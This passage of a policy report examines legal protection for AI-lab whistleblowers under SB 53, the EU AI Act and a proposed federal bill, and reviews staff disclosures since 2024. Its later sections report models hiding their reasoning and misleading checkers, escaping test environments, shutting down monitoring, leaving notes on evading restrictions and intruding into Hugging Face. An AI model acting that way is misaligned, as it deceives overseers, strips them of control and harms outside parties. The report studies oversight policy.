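All the retaliation claims from Saint Lucie that year were closed as unsubstantiated, so an agency that looked only at individual cases might have concluded that nothing was wrong. Follow-up inspectors found no new problems in March 2025. In the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, reports from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025.

### When the regulator already knows

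These procedures are of little use if the regulator already tolerates the hazard. George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 1992 he found that the plant was moving all the hot fuel from one of its reactors into a storage pool at refuelling, although its safety analysis assumed that it would normally move about a third. The plant sometimes did this much sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. If the pool's cooling system had failed, the water could have boiled and released radiation.

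Galatis spent about 18 months trying to persuade his managers. He then went to the NRC and learned that its staff had known about the practice for years and let it continue.

In August 1995 Galatis and a campaign group petitioned the NRC to suspend the reactor's licence. Time magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were out of service. Two stayed shut for more than two years, and the reactor Galatis had complained about never restarted.

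Galatis's report served as detection for the public but as amplification for the NRC's staff, who already had the facts. The formal channel failed because it led to the people who had accepted the practice. A petition and a magazine cover probably did more to change their minds than another technical report would have. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if it receives a lab's confidential risk summaries and does nothing about them, since an employee who reports the same risk would only be repeating what the regulator already has on file.

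### Law-breaking or danger

Galatis could point to a licence that his plant was violating. Nuclear plants operate under such detailed rules that a dangerous practice usually breaks one of them. AI labs operate under far fewer rules, so the most important question about any law protecting AI whistleblowers is whether it covers reports of serious dangers that break no law.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects employees only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, either to a government agency or to someone in the company with the authority to deal with it. It doesn't protect an employee who warns that the lab is about to give a poorly understood model too much freedom on the lab's computers, unless some rule forbids that. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali,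 Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

There is a case for protecting only reports of lawbreaking. A court can compare conduct with the text of a law, but danger is a matter of judgement, and AI researchers often disagree about it. An employer might reasonably worry that any employee who loses an argument about risk could become impossible to dismiss. Laws that protect reports of danger usually address this by requiring the employee to have reasonable grounds for believing that there is a specific and substantial danger, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

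Legislators can close the gap by protecting reports of danger directly, or by outlawing more kinds of dangerous conduct so that people who report it are reporting law-breaking. California has done some of both.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or have started to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

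Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that breaking any of these duties violates state law, so the general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports it.

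A company's own promises partly determine what its staff can safely report. If a lab promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model before internal use, an employee can report a skipped test as a violation. If the lab promises only to test models "as appropriate", the employee may have nothing to report. Vague frameworks therefore weaken employees' protection.

SB 53 also protects reports of danger where no one has broken the law, but only if they come from "covered employees". The statute, as published on FindLaw, defines these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke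 it.

LawAI points out that the definition of a covered employee could be read to include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and the courts may have to decide. Contractors are mostly left out, although Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue for including some of them. The omission is serious because labs often use contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses. Early drafts included contractors, but legislators narrowed the protection, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

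The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that what the company is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, and that this danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

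- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects to several parts of this definition. A danger that threatens 49 people doesn't count, and neither does one that would kill hundreds in separate incidents. The definition also excludes any cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out, however large. New York's general law, by comparison, protects reports of significant harm to even one person. A threshold of 50 deaths might make sense for deciding which companies to regulate, but it makes less sense to have employees estimate deaths before they report a hazard, particularly when the hazard is new and nobody knows how bad it could get.

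Covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over them, or to another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or the public. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

Large developers must send monthly updates to anyone who uses their anonymous internal channel. At least once a quarter, they must also show the reports and responses to their officers and directors, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. This ensures that a concern reaches the top of the company, which talking to a supervisor does not. Covered employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their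 anonymity, suffer retaliation and have no claim under this part of the law.

The remedies are stronger. According to the text of SB 53 on FindLaw, an employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees because employers seldom admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one can prove that a dismissal like this was retaliation. SB 53 would put much of the burden of proof on the company, but only if the original report qualified, and child safety is outside the law's definition of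 catastrophic risk.

A court can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, which could help an employee who can't wait years for a judgment. The court has to consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees, and the order stays in effect during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a much more credible threat.

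### Two employees at the same lab

Suppose a lab in San Francisco plans to let a new internal model run its own experiments unsupervised over a weekend. Tests show that the model can escape its restricted environment and break into outside systems. The lab's published framework doesn't mention this situation, and no incident has happened yet, so the plan breaks no law.

Suppose a researcher who tests whether models can escape writes to the Attorney General, attaching her test results and explaining how an escaped model could shut down hospital networks. She is a covered employee under SB 53 because she assesses the risk of losing control of models. The danger she reports is specific, and she has reasonable grounds to think it could injure more than 50 people in one incident. If the lab fires her the following week, she can sue under SB 53, and the lab will have to prove that it would have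 fired her anyway.

An engineer who maintains the lab's billing software sees the same results in a shared chat channel and sends the Attorney General the same letter. Assessing or managing these risks isn't part of his job, so he almost certainly isn't a covered employee. The plan breaks no law, so the general whistleblower law doesn't protect him either. The lab could fire him for the letter without violating either statute.

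The engineer would have had protection if the framework had promised that a human would always supervise such experiments, because he would have been reporting a violation. SB 53 would not have explicitly protected the researcher if she had sent her letter to a newspaper instead, even if the experiment was due to start within hours.

The engineer would have more protection at the same lab's New York office. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when no one has broken the law. Illinois's general whistleblower law has given similar protection to reports of danger since January 2025. Both states also have frontier AI laws, but the general laws may be more useful to a worker deciding whether to report a danger, because they don't require 50 casualties. But most employees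 of the American labs work in California, so California's narrower law matters more.

### The European Union

The EU has mostly relied on making more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of various EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, these have included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

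The directive covers only breaches, but the AI Act makes it a breach to ignore many serious dangers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An employee who sees a lab ignoring one of these risks can therefore report a breach without showing that 50 people might die.

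The directive also protects more people than SB 53. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which explains the law, lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers alongside employees. They can report inside the organisation, to an authority or, in some situations, to the public, such as when the public interest is urgently at stake or they risk retaliation.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, postponing its rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The amendment didn't change the whistleblowing article or its start date. The postponement still affects whistleblowers indirectly, because a company can't breach a rule that doesn't apply yet. Someone who reports today that a high-risk system fails the postponed requirements may have little protection under the AI Act, though other EU laws might cover the problem.

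The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, runs the online *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* for people with a professional connection to a company the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are, which solves the problem the NRC had with the anonymous report from Quad Cities. People without a professional connection have a separate complaint tool.

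According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then has three months to give feedback on what it has done, or six in exceptional circumstances.

The tool accepts reports from more people than the directive protects. Suppose two researchers at an American lab, one in Paris on a French contract and one in San Francisco on a Californian contract, report that the lab skipped a required assessment of cyberattack risk. The Paris researcher has legal protection against dismissal. AIWI says the directive's protection depends on a contract governed by EU law, so the San Francisco researcher has to rely on the AI Office keeping the report confidential. California's SB 53 protects reports of danger only if they go to listed recipients, and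 a European regulator isn't one of them. Most of the people closest to the training of the largest American models are in the San Francisco researcher's position.

### Attempts at a federal law

No federal law in the United States specifically protects AI whistleblowers. On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill to create one. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill (Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

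According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill before Congress would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety. It would therefore protect the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out, as well as the billing engineer in the example above if he reasonably believed that the lab was ignoring the danger.

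In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, possibly including this one.

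The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, someone would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and appear keen to investigate AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party's plans for AI policy as still unclear.

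Congress could also reduce existing protection. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The two later split the draft into 11 bills. In September, when none of the bills had reached the House floor, Obernolte said they could be recombined for a vote in December.

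The draft would leave in place general state laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, so New York's general whistleblower law would probably survive. SB 53's employee provisions are at greater risk. Even if a court treated them as ordinary employment law and let them stand, overriding the rest of SB 53 would remove the duties to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. Employees outside the safety team would then have far fewer violations to report. A federal replacement could restore these duties, and Obernolte also co-sponsors the federal whistleblower bill. But if Congress passed the override without that bill, many employees could have less protection than they do now.

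### Paying people to report

Rewards could compensate employees for risks that these laws don't remove. The studies of corporate fraud already described found that rewards lead more employees to report fraud without increasing the number of worthless cases. Most US reward programmes pay a share of the money the government collects. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays 10% to 30% when penalties exceed $1 million.

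Regulators have paid at least one large reward for reporting a safety hazard. In 2021 the US road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer. He had reported five years earlier that the company was failing to deal properly with engines that could seize while the car was moving. The reward was 30% of what the regulator had collected from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia.

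The same formula would work poorly under SB 53, which caps most penalties at $1 million per violation. A 30% share of one maximum penalty is $300,000. The invented researcher from earlier has a 30% chance of losing $2 million in shares, an expected loss of $600,000. If her report has a 20% chance of leading to that penalty, her expected reward is $60,000, a tenth of her expected loss, so she would need a reason other than money to report.

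A reward based on penalties also pays nothing for a warning about a danger that involves no violation of the law. If a lab responds to a warning by fixing the problem before anyone gets hurt, there may be no penalty to share, so the most useful warnings could earn the least. An agency could instead pay a fixed sum for information that led a lab to remove a serious hazard. It would need staff who could judge how serious the hazard was and whether the lab would have found it without the warning. SB 53's employee provisions offer no reward.

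### Who reads the reports

No agency appears to have published a count of the AI reports it has received from employees. SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to produce an annual report with anonymised totals from January 2027. Until such figures appear, it is impossible to say how much employees use the new channels or what share of their concerns the authorities confirm. The NRC's 18% would be a useful comparison for that share.

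The agencies may struggle to evaluate the reports they receive. When a plant worker reports a faulty valve, the NRC can send an inspector who understands the equipment, or ask the plant's owner to investigate and have its own engineers check the answer. A state lawyer would find it much harder to evaluate a report that a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. The obvious people to ask work at the lab and may already have rejected the concern. LawAI argues that both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services need access to specialist expertise to evaluate such reports.

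They also have limited powers. According to LawAI, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Even if the law fully protected the researcher in the San Francisco example for her letter, the experiment could still start on Friday evening.

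The EU is better prepared. Its AI Office has an advisory panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was adding staff as enforcement began. The Commission warns that enforcement will also depend on member states giving their national authorities enough resources.

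The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can demand documents, order a company to give it access to a system, question staff and bring in outside experts. If a company refuses, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also enter a company's premises and copy its records, but only in the EU, and the leading American labs do most of their training elsewhere.

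## What AI lab employees have disclosed since 2024

There is no official count of reports from AI lab staff, so the evidence about what they reveal comes from cases that became public, mostly through journalists, open letters and posts on the social network X. The table lists the main cases. Lead time is the time from the disclosure to the first known harm of the kind it concerned.

| Date | What staff disclosed | New fact or opinion | Who received it | Lead time | What followed |
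|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter: confidentiality agreements stop staff from describing risks | Mostly opinion, with one allegation about a past test | AI companies and the public | None, as the test took place in 2022 | Some influence on whistleblower bills |
| April 2025 | OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days | New fact | Financial Times | No known harm from shorter tests | Scrutiny from Congress |
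| September 2025 | xAI workers were encountering AI-generated child abuse material | New fact | Business Insider | About 14 weeks | Official investigations, but only after the harm |
| Months before July 2026 | OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests | A judgement about company practice | OpenAI executives | Months | No new safeguards, according to the staff who warned |
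| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*: 1,171 staff want tools for slowing AI development | Opinion | US government and the public | Not measurable | Lab leaders endorsed a slowdown in September |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation: AI developers fear that AI could kill everyone | Opinion, and an account of what colleagues say in private | The public | Not measurable | Calls for a slowdown and for regulation |
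| November 2026 | Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest internal models are unsafe to release | Opinion, with general claims about how the models behave | Axios | No known harm so far | Calls for congressional oversight |

### Facts about what companies do

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing told the Financial Times that the company now gave testers days to examine a new model. It had previously allowed months (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). GPT-4, released in 2023, got six months, and one current tester called the new pace reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

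The testers said they had found some dangerous abilities only two months into a six-month test, according to the summary in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them. The testers also said that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released.

Before this disclosure, outsiders knew that OpenAI tested its models but not for how long. According to AIWI, the account was supported by METR, which had worked with OpenAI as an outside tester. A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, because a company can automate work that people used to do by hand. The disclosure established that OpenAI had shortened its testing, but it didn't identify a dangerous model that the tests had missed.

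The warnings about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were more specific, and serious harm followed. Business Insider (2025) interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers for an investigation of the company's chatbot, Grok, published in September. Twelve of them said they had seen large amounts of explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse images, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). AIWI's summary overstates this by attributing the testimony to all 30.

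The workers could describe what they had seen, but the evidence about xAI's response came from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States. The center said that xAI had filed no reports for 2024. Tangermann points out in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed some.

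Safety staff at X, which hosts Grok, had also warned their managers repeatedly that the company's AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that these staff struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. One worker who handled Grok's images estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone.

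In December 2025 xAI built its image editor into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said he wasn't aware of Grok generating any naked images of minors.

The wave of images began 99 days after Business Insider's article. As an early warning, the article was a good one because it concerned a specific hazard, came from people who handled the evidence, and left the company time to act. But xAI made the tool more widely available, and regulators in California, Britain and the European Union announced investigations only after the images had spread. X then restricted some kinds of image, and xAI started hiring more safety staff.

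xAI's reporting did improve. In a letter to Senator Grassley, Fernández (2026), who runs the company's government affairs in the Americas, said that xAI had submitted more than 135,000 reports to the child-protection centre in 2025. He didn't say when in 2025 the reports began, so it is hard to tell whether the workers' disclosure had anything to do with the change.

An employer can dispute a former worker's memory much more easily than its own written policy, and a leaked document produced a faster result at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters reported on 200 pages of internal rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. AIWI credits an anonymous employee with the disclosure. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

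### Statements of belief

Other disclosures have mainly revealed what staff think. On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the labs accountable, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from taking their concerns to anyone except the companies.

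The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It also asked companies to tolerate public criticism that didn't reveal trade secrets, and not to punish anyone who published confidential information about a risk after the other routes had failed.

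The letter named no dangerous model or skipped test. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the interviews that accompanied the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied the claim.

Later reporting supported at least part of this allegation. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the two companies' joint safety board had not cleared it. Most readers of the vague complaint in June 2024 could not have known that there was apparently a real event behind it.

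AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing California's SB 53 and the proposed federal whistleblower law, though it also says the direct link is unknown. That assessment seems fair, because the letter identified a gap in the law that legislators later tried to close, but other people were also lobbying to close it.

By July 2026 the labs' own leaders were making similar statements. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared that month with the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately slow AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to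 slow down yet.

An employee who signs the same statement as the chief executive takes little risk, which probably helps explain why so many signed. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. The statement is good evidence that concern was widespread, but much weaker evidence of any particular hazard. The signatories are also not independent sources, since they work at a few companies where colleagues read the same test results.

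Jacob Coxon's resignation got far more attention. On 8 September 2026 he left Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives and senior researchers toned this down for the press but expressed fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

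In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for the company's products, though he still held shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that competition would push it to do so in future.

Coxon therefore revealed how people at the labs talk in private, not a broken promise or an alarming test result. This surprised outsiders more than his colleagues. According to The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that it was what they had all been saying. Much of the evidence behind the warnings was already public. Marks pointed to models that had recently hacked their way out of test environments, as Fortune (2026) reported. Coxon was shaken by METR's published investigation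 of one such case, the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Coxon's resignation drew wide attention, and his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the idea. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations and regulation. But President Trump called a slowdown a "hoax", and OpenAI and Anthropic kept developing more powerful models, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*.

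### Models that outsiders have not seen

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some believed researchers could fix the problems, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

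Anthropic had already told Axios in August that it trains many model versions it doesn't intend to release. The new information was that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers, or had written misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. People with knowledge of the tests said that controlling the models had become difficult and at times impossible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

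If this is accurate, it may be the most important technical claim that lab employees have made in public, because safety teams rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning to learn what it is doing. But an outsider can't evaluate the claim without knowing which models behaved this way, in what tests and how often. "Many employees" is also vague, since it could mean a majority of the safety researchers or a small minority of the whole staff.

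Neither company has treated the concern as absurd. Anthropic told Axios that a model can be dangerous even if it is never released, and it left open the possibility of slowing its work at some cost to itself. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. That delay came before the article, so it can't have resulted from it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Testimony to Congress, supported by documents, would be much easier to assess than anonymous quotations.

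### Did anyone warn of the escapes in summer 2026?

Some OpenAI employees warned about the conditions that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but the public record shows only internal warnings. Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages and described them on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, the company added no new security measures.

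The emails were an early warning of a hazard, weak monitoring, though they apparently didn't predict an attack on another company. OpenAI's staff later saw more direct evidence. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports, from the company's own account, that by 26 May models under test had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. The intrusion began 46 days later, on 11 July. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

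According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, an agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems on how to get around internal restrictions, and models had reportedly shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests. After the intrusion, an anonymous employee told TIME that models had escaped their test environments before and that the company always tried to fix the vulnerabilities. Others said that simultaneous tests produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up.

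No public record shows that an OpenAI employee took these concerns to a regulator, an external evaluator or a journalist before July. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, gave the first public account of it. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar intrusions by their own models, and no public record shows that their staff had given warning either.

At OpenAI, the first two of the four steps from hazard to action succeeded. Employees noticed a problem and told people with the power to fix it. The warning failed because the executives either didn't believe it or decided that the release schedule mattered more. A better internal reporting form would not have helped much, since the emails had already reached the top of the company. An outsider with the authority to demand an answer might have helped, and would have had at least six weeks to act after the models first reached the internet.

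### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext and that OpenAI punished them for their safety work. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account.

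All three had worked on keeping AI models' reasoning visible. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which gives staff a way to notice bad intentions. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that companies should preserve this ability. In the summer of 2026, people at several labs were discussing new designs that would do more of their reasoning out of sight.

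Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel and, by August, had written a similar proposal with colleagues. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

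OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company, and METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak objected internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while the head of safety research wanted to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's internal chat system and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its report in late August.

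On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. That month its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI fired all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

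Their accounts of those meetings differ in the details. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni says he was accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked secrets. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had once needed it for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once.

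On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on such contact, so employees wouldn't have to guess what OpenAI allowed.

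OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agrees with the letter on outside assessment and monitoring. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It didn't object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

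OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. Nor has it published evidence that any of them was the source for The Information. Greenblatt denies giving reporters confidential information, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since employers often keep personnel matters private and a full explanation might reveal the secret it was trying to protect. It might also be silent because its case is weak.

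In a similar, earlier case, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking, but he says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Both cases are disputed, and two are too few to establish a pattern.

Legal protection is limited. SB 53 might cover what Balesni told his superiors, if a court agreed that he was reporting a specific and substantial danger. METR and Redwood Research are not among the recipients it lists, so an employee who shares a concern with them has to rely on the employer's permission. If it is unclear what the employer permits, a cautious employee will share much less than is allowed.

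The evidence that the dismissals frightened other staff comes mostly from the people dismissed. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is plausible, but it is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute. Nobody has published figures comparing how often OpenAI's employees raised concerns or contacted outside evaluators before and after October.

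However, the dismissals didn't silence everyone at the two companies. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios in November, though they did so anonymously, as frightened employees also would. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company, so it had not ended such access. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic made a similar arrangement with METR and told its employees to share information with the evaluators, except in categories such as the design of its models. This written rule is close to what the three researchers had asked for.

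### How often does speaking out work?

The largest collection of cases is AIWI's March 2026 review, which covers six named cases and 16 anonymous ones. According to AIWI, all six named cases affected the company concerned. Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla contributed to the recall of 2 million vehicles. Shane Jones's complaints about violent and sexual output from Microsoft's image generator led to changes in the product. Jones still works at Microsoft.

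These cases don't establish a 100% success rate. AIWI found more than 70 cases and chose 22 for publication, with more to follow. It selected them for their relevance to AI safety and frontier companies, but successes may be overrepresented because it is easier to write a case study about someone who achieved something. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 of the 70 cases involved named people. If the 34 unpublished cases of those 40 had no effect, the success rate would be 15% (6 ÷ 40). Even the full list includes only disclosures that became known.

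AIWI also defines impact generously, counting increased public or regulatory scrutiny, so almost any disclosure that makes the news would qualify. It sometimes credits a disclosure with events that merely followed it. For example, it lists a French police raid on xAI's offices among the results of a newspaper investigation published days earlier, although regulators elsewhere had opened their own investigations before the article appeared. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review their case studies but didn't contact the companies.

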